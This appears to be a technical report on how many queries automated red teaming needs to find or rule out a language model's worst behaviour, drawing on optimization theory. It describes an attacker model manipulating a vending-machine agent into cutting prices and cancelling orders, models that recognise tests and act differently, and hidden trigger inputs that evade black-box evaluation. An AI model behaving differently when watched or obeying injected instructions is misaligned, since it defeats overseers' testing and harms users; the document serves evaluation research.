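# How many queries automated red teaming needs to find, or rule out, a model's worst behaviour

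## Red teaming as a search for a maximum

Automated red teaming uses software to look for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. The name comes from security, where a "red team" attacks a system to expose its weak points. People first red teamed large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by typing in requests that the model should refuse and noting when it complied. Developers now use other models to do much of that work.

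Automated red teaming runs in a loop. A program proposes an input, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the program uses the score to choose its next input. A search that chooses each query based on earlier answers is called an adaptive search. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), the loop has four roles. A goal generator picks the bad behaviour to aim for, an attacker (itself a language model) writes candidate inputs, the target system responds, and a scorer, which can be another language model, a fixed rule or a small classifier, grades the response. In *SecPO* (2026), a paper on defending models against prompt injection (instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads), the attacker also gets a history of its recent attempts and the judge's feedback. The attacker in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026),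 a model that the company trained for red teaming, likewise sends a prompt, observes the reply and tries again.

Early automated red teaming was less systematic. According to the short history in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), researchers at first had language models write test cases. In 2023, Lee and colleagues treated the task as a search problem and used Bayesian optimization, a method for finding high values of a function with few evaluations.

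Red teaming is now an established part of testing before release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the common ways to assess a model's risks, and describes its advantage over a fixed benchmark as letting testers tailor their inputs to the system and search for its worst-case behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports new rounds of automated red teaming and repeat tests against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its own safeguards) from earlier rounds. Anthropic used an automated behavioral audit in its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Such an audit takes 2,300 sessions per model, according to a third-party summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*. The sessions start from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, in which an investigator model probes the target and a separate judge model scores the target's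 behaviour.

### The score, the query and the worst case

Mathematically, the loop is a search for the maximum of a function that nobody can see in full. The input space, X, is the set of all inputs the searcher may send, and it depends on what an adversary could control. OpenAI defines this separately for each of GPT-Red's training environments, where the attacker might control part of a file, a web page banner, an email body or a tool's output. In Anthropic's audit, the investigator can set the target's standing instructions, write the user's turns and invent tool results, so a single input can be an entire staged conversation.

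For an input x in X, the score f(x) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad the model's output on x is. The worst case, max f, is the largest score over all of X. A query runs the model on one chosen input and scores the output, and the budget is the number of queries the searcher can make. When the budget runs out, the highest score found is the searcher's best candidate for the worst case.

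Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat red teaming as nearly this kind of search. They score each prompt from 0 to 1 in each of six threat categories, cap the number of prompts, and look for the set with the highest weighted total. They also require the prompts to differ from one another and to cover the categories, since a developer learns little from fifty variants of one failure. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, their program found 47 validated vulnerabilities, while human experts with the same budget found 12. A developer can use these counts to compare the two searches, but not to estimate how far the worst prompt found falls short of the worst that exists.

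Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can draw a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. We therefore define f(x) as the expected score over the model's possible outputs on x. A searcher can only estimate it from repeated samples, and the estimate improves slowly as the number of samples grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws between 0 and 1, shows that 185 samples of one input are enough to estimate f(x) to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a million queries cover about 5,400 inputs. A sensible searcher would sample most inputs once and resample only the promising ones.

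An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose each output scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, and x fails on one try in a hundred. Then f(x) is 0.01, which looks safe, yet a user who sends x a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the choice between one attempt and the best of several as part of the definition of what a test measures. That definition should also include the model's settings. They ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is). The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts became far more varied. Changing the settings therefore changes f, even if the average across prompts hardly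 moves.

Judges err as well. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion for a failure, which testers want to draw conclusions about, from the judge they use in its place. In *Value Probes* (2026), the judge model ends its reply with a whole number from 0 to 100, which the program divides by 100. During the search, the program takes the median of three such scores, which reduces the noise from the judge but not the randomness of the target. If the program cannot parse the judge's number, it records a 0, so a terrible output can be logged as harmless. Scores that are too high are a particular problem in a search for a maximum, because a program that moves towards high scores also moves towards inputs that the judge overrates.

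The f that a tester samples may also differ from the one users encounter. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, where a judge found that in 43 percent of the transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. If a model can tell staged inputs from real ones, the two are different points of X, and a search over staged inputs alone leaves the real ones unqueried.

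### Three claims about failure

People use red-team results to support three different claims, and reports often fail to distinguish them. An *existence claim* is that a particular input x fails. A *worst-case claim* is that no allowed input scores above some threshold τ (max f ≤ τ). A *rate claim* is that the failure rate, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution fails, is below some number p.

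One successful attack is enough to prove that a system can fail. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. A careful tester would repeat the input to see how often it works and check the judge's verdict by hand, but neither step takes many queries.

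A worst-case claim covers every input in X, including those nobody tried. A single failing input refutes it, but no list of harmless answers proves it, because an unqueried input can have any score unless some assumption ties it to the queried ones. A search that finds no failure gives a null result, which is weaker than a worst-case claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". A hurried reader will still take this careful wording to mean that no such jailbreak exists. Bengio and colleagues warn against this inference because red teams often miss bugs, especially when their access or resources are limited.

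An OpenAI comparison shows how much a search can miss. Human red teamers and GPT-Red both attacked GPT-5.1 in the same set of prompt-injection scenarios. The humans found a working attack in 13 percent of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84 percent. So the humans missed a working attack in at least 71 percent of the scenarios.

Rate claims are the most common in published results, and they mean little without the distribution of attempts behind them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a red-teaming competition from November 2026. In it, 4,508 red teamers made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model 157,308 times (2.8 percent). GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3 percent, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest, at 11.4 percent. The entrants broke both models, so existence claims hold for both, and the percentages rank the models by how often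 these entrants' messages worked.

Two figures for one model make the dependence clearer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. In a separate account of its work on Astra, OpenAI reports that the same model refused 59 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, so it did not refuse 41 percent. Both figures can be right because the tests count different kinds of failure on different inputs. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the lower figure comes from an attacker the model had been trained against.

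A worst-case claim implies a rate claim for every distribution over X, but the converse does not hold. Random sampling can bound a failure rate without any assumption about f, but that bound does not limit how bad the worst failure can be. At a success rate of 0.05 percent, a million injections like GPT-Red's would still include about 500 successes.

### What query complexity measures

To ask how many queries a search needs, one has to fix what the search must achieve and which functions it might face. Let F be a class of functions, namely all the score functions that the searcher regards as possible before the first query. Let the tolerance ε be the amount by which the best score found may fall below max f. The query complexity of the task is then the smallest number n for which the following statement is true:

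*There is an algorithm that makes at most n queries and, for every f in F, finds an input x with f(x) ≥ max f − ε.*

The algorithm must be fixed before f is chosen, and it must work for every f in the class. If the requirement were only that for every f some algorithm works, it would be trivially met, because for any model there is a program that sends that model's worst prompt as its first query, though nobody knows which program it is. A stored list of old jailbreaks resembles such a program, since it does very well on the model it came from but offers no guarantee for other models.

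To prove that n queries are enough, we give an algorithm that uses n queries and comes within ε of the maximum on every function in F. To prove that n queries are too few, we take an arbitrary algorithm limited to n queries and construct a function in F on which it misses the maximum by more than ε. This function can differ from one algorithm to another. An algorithm that makes random choices is usually required to succeed with a stated probability, such as two thirds, on each function in F.

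Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed this way of counting in *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization*, published in English in 1983. In their framework, an optimizer can learn about a function only by querying an oracle, a black box that returns the function's value at a chosen point and sometimes its slope. The measure is called oracle complexity because it counts only the queries, not the calculation between them. In the same period, Joseph Traub and Henryk Woźniakowski developed information-based complexity, a broader theory of problems, such as computing integrals and solving differential equations, in which a computer must answer a question about a function from finitely many pieces of information about it.

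For a convex (bowl-shaped) function with a fixed number of variables and limited steepness, the number of queries needed to come within ε of the minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes about the same number of extra queries. Nobody has shown that a language model's score has this shape.

This framework puts no limit on computation, so a lower bound on queries holds however capable the attacker is and however much it reasons between queries. An attacker that knows something about f in advance can succeed with fewer queries than the bound, which the theory represents by using a smaller class F. A structural assumption is a claim about f that the searcher makes before the search and that lets observed scores bound unobserved ones.

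### A budget of one million queries

As a running example, suppose a developer gives its red team one million queries, with scores from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. This budget is large but realistic. Participants in Gray Swan's competition made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models over twelve days, or about 220,000 user messages per model. Anthropic's 2,300 audit sessions are a smaller effort, although one session may include many queries because an investigator can rewind and restart conversations within it.

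We assume each query returns f(x) exactly, with no noise from the model or the judge. This favours the red team. A red team with exact scores could add the noise itself, so a query budget that is too small with exact scores is also too small with noisy ones.

If the tolerance is 0.1 and the model's worst case is 0.95, the search succeeds when it finds an input that scores at least 0.85. Suppose the highest score after a million queries is 0.2. If the team can prove that its method always meets the tolerance, it can conclude that no allowed input scores above 0.3. Without that proof, the team knows only that the worst case is at least 0.2.

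## Why a finite search proves nothing about unqueried inputs by itself

Suppose the red team uses its million queries and every score is 0. The scores alone cannot support the conclusion that no allowed input makes the model fail. Four premises are enough to show why.

1. The searcher learns about the model only from the scores of the inputs it queries.
2. The search stops after finitely many queries and leaves at least one allowed input unqueried.
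3. The class of possible models contains one that scores the same as the safe model on every queried input and fails on an unqueried one.
4. The searcher decides whether to call a model safe from the record of queries and scores alone.

The search sends both models the same first query and gets the same score, so it sends both the same second query, and so on to the end. The two records are therefore identical, and any rule that classifies the safe model as safe also wrongly classifies the failing model as safe. A rule can avoid this mistake only by never classifying any model as safe.

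The argument also covers searches that make random choices, including attackers that are themselves language models. In *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization*, Serré, Kalogeratos and Vayatis (2025) prove that if two functions agree on a set E, any adaptive search is exactly as likely to produce a given sequence of points inside E on one function as on the other. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

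*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of language models. The theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many interactions, that a model may react to signs of being tested, and that two possible models behave alike on the tested interactions but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the tests cannot tell the two models apart. Santos-Grueiro presents this as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility, which is fair because the theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists and does not prove it.

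### One failure among N inputs

If a system has four allowed inputs and exactly one of them fails, there are four possible score functions, one for each input that could fail. If all four functions are equally likely, one query finds the failure with probability 1/4, and two different queries find it with probability 1/2.

If exactly one of N inputs, chosen uniformly at random, causes a failure, q distinct queries find it with probability q/N. Adaptive search does no better. Every score is 0 until the search finds the failure, so earlier scores provide no information about which unqueried input to try next, and the searcher could have fixed all q queries in advance.

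If exactly one of a billion inputs fails, a million queries find it one time in a thousand. To find it with probability two thirds, the searcher needs about 667 million queries. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* shows that when n of N inputs fail, a search that never repeats a query takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) queries on average to find the first failure, averaged over all possible placements of the failures. For one failure in a billion inputs, that is about 500 million queries. The average falls to a million only if 999 of the billion inputs fail.

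The conclusion does not depend on placing the failure at random, which only simplifies the arithmetic. If a search succeeds with probability q/N on average over all places, its probability of success is q/N or less for at least one of them. So for any search fixed in advance, there is a model with a single failure that the search misses at least 999 times in a thousand. A team can rule out a failure with certainty only by querying all N inputs, since the last one could be the failure.

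### Searches that run forever

Many optimization methods come with proofs that they converge in the long run. *Global optimization requires global information* (Baritompa and Stephens, 1996; journal version 1998) examines what such methods can achieve on continuous spaces without global information, meaning facts about the function as a whole, such as a limit on its steepness. Even with unlimited time, a deterministic algorithm of this kind must sample a dense set, with points arbitrarily close to every point in the space, to be sure of finding the optimum value. If it never samples some small region, the function can have a narrow spike there that rises above every sampled value.

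Randomizing the search does not remove the limit. Baritompa and Stephens show that there are functions on which a randomized method's probability of success is arbitrarily small. Their example is simulated annealing as people use it in practice, which sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local optimum.

*Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) cites a 1989 theorem by Törn and Žilinskas that a search converges on all continuous functions if and only if the points it samples are always dense. A dense sample of a continuous space needs infinitely many points, so no finite search can produce one. For a finite set of prompts, the equivalent is to query every prompt.

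### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

Every search has some model that defeats it. If every possible function counts equally, a search also can't make up for its defeats by doing better than other searches on average. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, all searches that never repeat a query have the same average performance when the inputs and scores are both finite in number. For example, an algorithm that walks downhill in search of low values does no better over all functions than one that walks uphill (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

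Igel and Toussaint explain a later, sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem. When all functions in a class are equally likely, all searches perform equally well on average if and only if the class is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the scores among the inputs always gives another function in the class. The four functions with exactly one failure form such a class, so the q/N count is a small case of the theorem.

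The uniform average over all functions is a weak model of real systems, and it makes failures look easier to find than they may be. Suppose the only scores are 0 and 1. If all functions are equally likely, each input fails with probability one half, independently of the others. Any search then needs about two queries on average to find a failure, and has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding none in ten queries. Developers worry about a model that is safe on almost all inputs, but the uniform average gives such models almost no probability.

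Real models are also far too compact to be typical functions. A 40-gigabyte file holds 3.2 × 10¹¹ bits, so there are at most 2 to the power 3.2 × 10¹¹ models of that size. A trillion inputs allow 2 to the power 10¹² patterns of pass and fail, so models of that size can produce almost none of them.

The theorem requires a class of functions to be closed under permutation, and quite mild assumptions violate this condition. Igel and Toussaint show that a class of functions with limited steepness is not closed under permutation, because shuffling the scores can put the highest next to the lowest. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no such theorems hold for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

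Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and does not defend it as a description of the world. He also warns that showing the real distribution to be non-uniform does not, by itself, tell anyone which search to use. The two-models argument does not rely on an average. It needs only one failing model in the class, however unlikely, so it still holds where the no-free-lunch theorem fails.

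### Whether adaptive search escapes

A single hidden failure is a hard case for adaptive search, but adaptive search can also gain nothing on models with many triggers. Srivastava (2026) constructs a class of such models in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. Srivastava writes ε for the probability that an input is a trigger, but this report already uses ε for the tolerance, so we write p instead. Let m be the number of queries allowed. The proof of Theorem 5.1 is as follows.

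1. Draw a hash function h at random. It assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and it comes from an m-wise independent family, which means that the numbers assigned to any m different inputs are independent and uniformly spread.
2. Let the trigger set be all inputs with h(x) < p. The unsafe model misbehaves on these inputs and matches the safe model on all others.
3. Let the searcher choose its next query in any way it likes. The earlier answers depend on at most m − 1 hash values, and these carry no information about the value at a new input. The new query therefore hits the trigger set with probability p, however cleverly the searcher chose it.
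4. Add up the m chances. The probability that at least one query hits is at most mp.
5. If no query hits, the unsafe model has given exactly the answers the safe model would have given.
6. Now toss a coin to decide whether the searcher faces the safe model or a random unsafe one, and ask it to estimate the deployment risk, the average loss on the inputs that users send. The two risks differ by pL on average, where L is the extra loss on a trigger. Without a hit the searcher cannot tell which risk applies, and its expected error is at least (pL/4)(1 − mp). Its error on the worst model in the class can be no smaller than this average, by a standard argument known as Yao's minimax principle.

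The hash function can be a polynomial of degree m − 1 with random coefficients, computed in a finite number system. For example, when m = 2, the polynomial is a straight line with random slope and height, and knowing its value at one input reveals nothing about its value at another. Knowing its values at two inputs would determine the whole line, so the degree has to grow with the number of queries.

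If one input in ten million is a trigger, even the best adaptive attacker has at most a 10 percent chance of finding a trigger in a million queries.

Srivastava acknowledges that the theorem does not describe a model that passes its tests and then fails often in deployment. The hash scatters triggers evenly over all inputs, so on average users encounter them no more often than the red team does. The deployment risk is only of order p, which in this example is one failure in ten million uses. For unrestricted queries, Srivastava obtains a large gap between failure rates in testing and deployment only by giving the deployment side a cryptographic secret that the tester lacks.

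Even a failure rate of one in ten million can matter, because a service that handles a billion prompts a day would see about 100 failures daily. A single trigger, however rare, refutes a worst-case claim.

The sixth step also requires users' prompts to be spread over far more inputs than the searcher can query, a condition the theorem's statement leaves out. If every user sent the same prompt, the red team could query it once and know the deployment risk exactly. The fourth step's bound on hits, which is the part that matters when searching for the worst case, does not need this condition.

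### Testing the premises

Many outside testers see only scores, as assumed here, but a developer can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Reading the full replies would not help, since the failing model can match the safe one word for word on every queried input. Santos-Grueiro concludes that telling the two apart requires evidence beyond inputs and outputs, and adds that nobody yet knows how to establish that a given internal feature reflects robustly good behaviour.

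A red team can test every input to a small enough system. If a kiosk accepts only 10,000 different requests and always gives the same answer to each, a red team can try them all and prove a worst-case claim. For systems that accept unlimited inputs, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that any verifier that finishes in finite time has inspected only a bounded part of their behaviour.

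Adding more tests of the same kind may not help much. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a toy world in which an agent must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but in deployment the guardrails are there only half the time. One agent takes the safe path when it detects dense guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. It passes all 1,000 tests and would pass another 1,000 from the same generator.

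Making tests resemble real use limits how differently a model can behave in testing and in deployment. Santos-Grueiro proves that the total variation distance between a model's behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I), where I is the information that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. If I is zero, the two distributions of behaviour are the same. But this bound applies to overall behaviour, on which a one-in-ten-million failure has almost no effect.

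A tester may also reject the premise that the verdict rests on the record alone, and use outside knowledge, such as how the developer trained the model. That is reasonable, but the knowledge helps only if it rules out the failing model. The argument then depends on the premise that such a model is possible.

Santos-Grueiro found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning was enough to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. This shows that a model can behave well under one set of tests and differently outside it, but not how often training produces such a model by accident. Srivastava also warns that worst-case constructions provide little information about typical trained models.

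The strongest objection to this argument is that trained models are not arbitrary functions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) collects evidence that real data and neural networks favour simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and even language models with random weights showed the same tendency. Networks designed for vision still favoured correct labels over random ones when given tables of data, such as records of airline delays, rearranged into images. On this view, training would hardly ever produce a model that is harmless on a billion inputs and disastrous on one.

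This objection works well against the uniform average but less well against the failing model. A program that is safe except on one input is barely longer than a program that is safe everywhere, because it takes only about 30 bits to single out one input in a billion. Srivastava's triggers take more bits to describe, but not prohibitively many. For a million queries and prompts of up to 1,000 bytes, the polynomial has a million coefficients of about 1,000 bytes each, or one gigabyte. A preference for short programs therefore does not exclude either model. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems on which a learner generalizes badly, which are their subject, from adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails.

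The objection may still be right in a more specific form. Perhaps failures in language models always come in families, so that any prompt that causes a failure has a great many paraphrases that do too. If every family filled at least one hundred-thousandth of the input space, a million random queries would miss a given family less than once in 20,000 searches. But the red team has to state this structural assumption precisely enough to exclude the failing model, and then defend it with evidence other than the null result, because the failing model would have produced the same result.

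One such assumption, from software testing, is a bound on a machine's number of internal states. In 1956 Edward Moore proved that for any finite-state machine (a device with a fixed number of internal states) and any experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another. In a lecture on testing, the computer scientist Yannakakis therefore includes a bound on the number of states in the problem of identifying an unknown machine. The bound makes the task possible, but it can still take many tests. A machine can work like a combination lock, and a lock with ten buttons and a six-digit code has a million combinations to try.

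An assumption can also be true but too vague to use. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, assume only that the function has some finite Lipschitz constant, whose value the searcher does not know. They prove that for any search and any number of queries, there is such a function on which the search almost certainly misses the maximum by any chosen amount. If scores run from 0 to 1, a search can find only zeros on a model whose worst case is 1. The red team needs a number for the constant to draw any conclusion about the inputs it has not tried.

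## What smoothness buys and what it costs

A model can score 0 on a million inputs and 1 on the next because nothing so far limits how much its score may change from one input to another. A Lipschitz constant sets such a limit. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if every pair of inputs x and y satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two. On a graph of f, no straight line between two points of the curve is steeper than L.

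Under this condition, one query bounds the scores of all nearby inputs. Suppose L = 1 and the model scores 0.2 on x. An input at distance 0.1 from x can score at most 0.3, and an input at distance 0.5 can score at most 0.7. At distances of 0.8 or more, the query gives no useful upper bound, because no score exceeds 1.

The condition also limits how narrow a failure can be. If L = 10 and some input scores 1, every allowed input within a distance of 0.05 scores at least 0.5. The lone failure that every search missed in the previous section can then exist only if no other allowed input is close to it.

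To use a Lipschitz constant, the red team needs a way to measure the distance between inputs. Suppose for now that each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, so that X is the cube [0,1]^d, and that the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm). A ball of radius r, meaning all points within distance r of a centre, is then a cube with sides of length 2r. Text prompts are not lists of this kind, and measuring distances between them is a separate problem.

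### How many queries a known constant requires

Let k be L/(2ε), rounded up to a whole number. The red team cuts each side of the cube into k equal parts, which divides X into k^d small cubes, and queries the centre of each. Every input lies within 1/(2k) of some centre. That distance is at most ε/L, so the input scores at most ε more than that centre. This includes the worst input, so the highest score found is within ε of the maximum.

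No search can guarantee this with fewer queries. Once a search with fewer queries has finished, the proof constructs a function on which that search failed.

1. Run the search, adaptive or not, and answer every query with 0.
2. Draw a ball of radius ε/L around each queried point. If the search made fewer than k^d queries, the balls leave some point z uncovered. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this follows from volume alone: each ball fills at most 0.2^d of the cube, so fewer than 5^d balls cannot fill it. A similar argument works for other values.
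3. Put a cone-shaped bump at z, with a score that falls by L per unit of distance and reaches 0 before the nearest query. That query is more than ε/L away, so the bump can be higher than ε.
4. The function with this bump satisfies the Lipschitz condition and agrees with all the answers. Its maximum is more than ε above the best score found, which is 0.

This is the earlier argument about two indistinguishable models, with a limit added on how steep the failing model's bump can be. The limit gives the bump a minimum width, so the search can succeed by leaving no gap between queries wide enough to hold it.

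Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, proves for general input spaces that N(ε/L) queries are enough and at least N(ε/L) − 1 are necessary, where the covering number N(r) is the smallest number of balls of radius r that cover the space. The two bounds differ by one because Benning lets the search return an input it has not queried. For the cube, N(ε/L) is k^d, or about (L/2ε)^d. The result is a classic, and Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, cite Yurii Nesterov's 2003 textbook for it. It applies to the hardest function in the class, and many functions need far fewer queries.

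In the running example, with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the red team needs 5^d queries. Eight dimensions take 390,625 queries and nine take 1,953,125, so a budget of one million covers eight. If the highest score on the eight-dimensional grid is 0.2, the team can certify that no allowed input scores above 0.3. The table shows how the number of dimensions the same budget covers depends on L.

| Lipschitz constant L | Queries per axis | Dimensions covered | Queries used |
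|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 12 | 531,441 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 390,625 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 3 | 125,000 |
| 100 | 500 | 2 | 250,000 |

A larger budget helps surprisingly little. With L = 1, a billion queries cover 12 dimensions, so a thousandfold increase buys four more.

In 20 or more dimensions, a million queries guarantee no better tolerance than one query does. With L = 1, one query at the centre of the cube is within 0.5 of every input, so it guarantees a tolerance of 0.5. For a better guarantee, every corner must have a query less than 0.5 away. No query can be that close to two corners, so each corner needs its own, and a 20-dimensional cube has 1,048,576 corners.

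Letting the search make random choices helps little. If z is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube, the probability that n queries touch a bump barely higher than 0.1 is at most about n/5^d. For a million queries in 12 dimensions, that bound is 0.4 percent. Malherbe and Vayatis show that, even for searches that may randomize, the expected shortfall on the worst function shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) after n queries. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about 2^d times as many queries.

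Other smoothness conditions change the number of queries needed but leave d in the exponent. A Hölder condition replaces the distance in the Lipschitz condition by its α-th power, with α between 0 and 1, and so allows steeper changes over short distances. With L = 1 and α = 1/2, a tolerance of 0.1 requires balls of radius 0.01, or 50 queries per axis, so a million queries cover only three dimensions. Stronger smoothness reduces the count. If the r-th derivatives of f have a known bound, the count grows as (1/ε)^(d/r), as Benning notes from earlier work. A bound on second derivatives therefore lets the same budget cover roughly twice as many dimensions, which is still far too few for an input with thousands of coordinates.

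### The dimension that counts

The exponent is the dimension of the set of allowed inputs, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates used to describe an input. Benning states the count using the box-counting dimension, the number d for which the covering number N(r) grows like r^(−d) as r shrinks. A smooth m-dimensional surface has box-counting dimension m, whatever the dimension of the space around it.

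For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose a red team is testing a model on one image, and an adversary can change only its brightness, rotation and blur. The allowed images then form a three-dimensional set. If the team rescales each setting to run from 0 to 1, and the score has Lipschitz constant 1 in these settings, 125 queries are enough for a tolerance of 0.1.

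The team can also lower the exponent by assuming that f responds to only a few combinations of coordinates. In the extreme case, a *single-index* model, the outcome depends on the input only through one weighted sum of its coordinates. A searcher who knows the weights has a one-dimensional problem, however long the input is. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) studies these models for a related problem.

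These assumptions save so many queries that a red team will be tempted to make them without much evidence. In the image example, a null result over brightness, rotation and blur provides no information about an adversary who can also change individual pixels, unless the adversary can move only a short distance η away from the three-dimensional set. In that case, the Lipschitz condition ensures that the certificate weakens by at most Lη. With L = 1 (now measured in the space of all images) and η = 0.05, a bound of 0.3 becomes 0.35. If the adversary can choose any pixel values, the number of queries needed again grows exponentially with the full dimension.

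As with any structural assumption, evidence that a model ignores most of its input coordinates has to come from outside the search. For example, a filter that removes those coordinates before the input reaches the model guarantees that the system has low dimension.

A set of prompts with low dimension can still take many balls to cover, because the dimension describes only how fast the covering number grows as the radius shrinks. Any finite list of prompts has dimension zero, for example, but covering it at the radius the team needs may require an enormous number of balls.

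### When nobody knows the constant

In practice, the red team usually has to guess or estimate L, which we have so far treated as known. Malherbe and Vayatis propose one algorithm, LIPO, for when L is known and another, AdaLIPO, for when it is unknown.

LIPO draws a random candidate point x and computes an upper bound on its score. Each earlier query at a point x_i implies that the score at x is at most f(x_i) + L‖x − x_i‖, and the upper bound is the smallest of these values. If the bound is below the highest score found so far, x cannot be the maximum, and LIPO discards it without querying it. LIPO therefore queries only points that could still be the worst case.

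AdaLIPO does the same with an estimate of L. After each query, it computes the slope between every pair of queried points, |f(x_i) − f(x_j)| / ‖x_i − x_j‖, takes the largest, and rounds it up to the next value on a fixed list. With a set probability, it ignores the estimate and queries a random point, which protects the search from a bad estimate. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that AdaLIPO converges to the maximum on every Lipschitz function, although it may take a very long time.

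The estimate can guide a search, but it can't support a certificate, because the largest observed slope is a lower bound on the true constant and a certificate needs an upper bound. Suppose f is 0 everywhere in the eight-dimensional cube except on a cone with height 1 and radius 0.05, so that the true constant is 20. The base of the cone fills at most one hundred-millionth of the cube, so a million random queries have at least a 99 percent chance of all missing it. If they do, every observed slope is 0, and a team that trusted the estimate would wrongly conclude that the worst case is 0 rather than 1.

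Finding the steepest slope is itself a search for a maximum, over pairs of inputs, and it runs into the same difficulty as the original search. Malherbe and Vayatis show that after t random queries, for even t, the estimate is large enough with probability at least 1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2), where Γ is the probability that two random points show a slope above the next lower value on the list. If Γ is one in a million, a million queries guarantee only a 39 percent chance of a large enough estimate. The team doesn't know Γ either, because it depends on the function being searched. For a fixed list of values, they also show that the number of queries needed for a reliable estimate can grow exponentially with the dimension, because two random points in a high-dimensional cube hardly ever show a slope close to the steepest.

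Slopes between random points are an unreliable guide to how smooth a neural network is. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, discusses adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network err. Such changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance, so random sampling would make a network look smoother than it is.

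A cautious team could multiply its estimate of L by a safety factor, but this wouldn't help in the cone example, where the estimate would stay at 0. Where the estimate is positive, a safety factor can greatly increase the number of queries needed. In eight dimensions, doubling L from 1 to 2 raises that number from 390,625 to 100 million.

Researchers have studied the disadvantage of not knowing the smoothness most closely in *bandit problems*, where a player repeatedly chooses an option and receives a noisy reward. The usual measure of failure is *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Locatelli and Carpentier (2018) prove in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* that no strategy can achieve the best possible cumulative regret for every degree of smoothness without being told the smoothness. A strategy can do this if the player has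 some extra information about the function.

Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, calculates how much regret increases when the options lie on a line and the player doesn't know how smooth the reward is. If the reward is Lipschitz and the player knows the constant, the regret after T rounds grows as T^(2/3). Hadiji's algorithm needs to know neither the constant nor the exponent α, and in one version its regret grows as T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 instead of 10,000. A player can tune the algorithm to match the better rate at one degree of smoothness, but then does worse than an informed player at others. Earlier algorithms take the smoothness as an input, and Hadiji notes that their guarantee is weak if the player assumes too little smoothness and may not hold if the player assumes too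 much.

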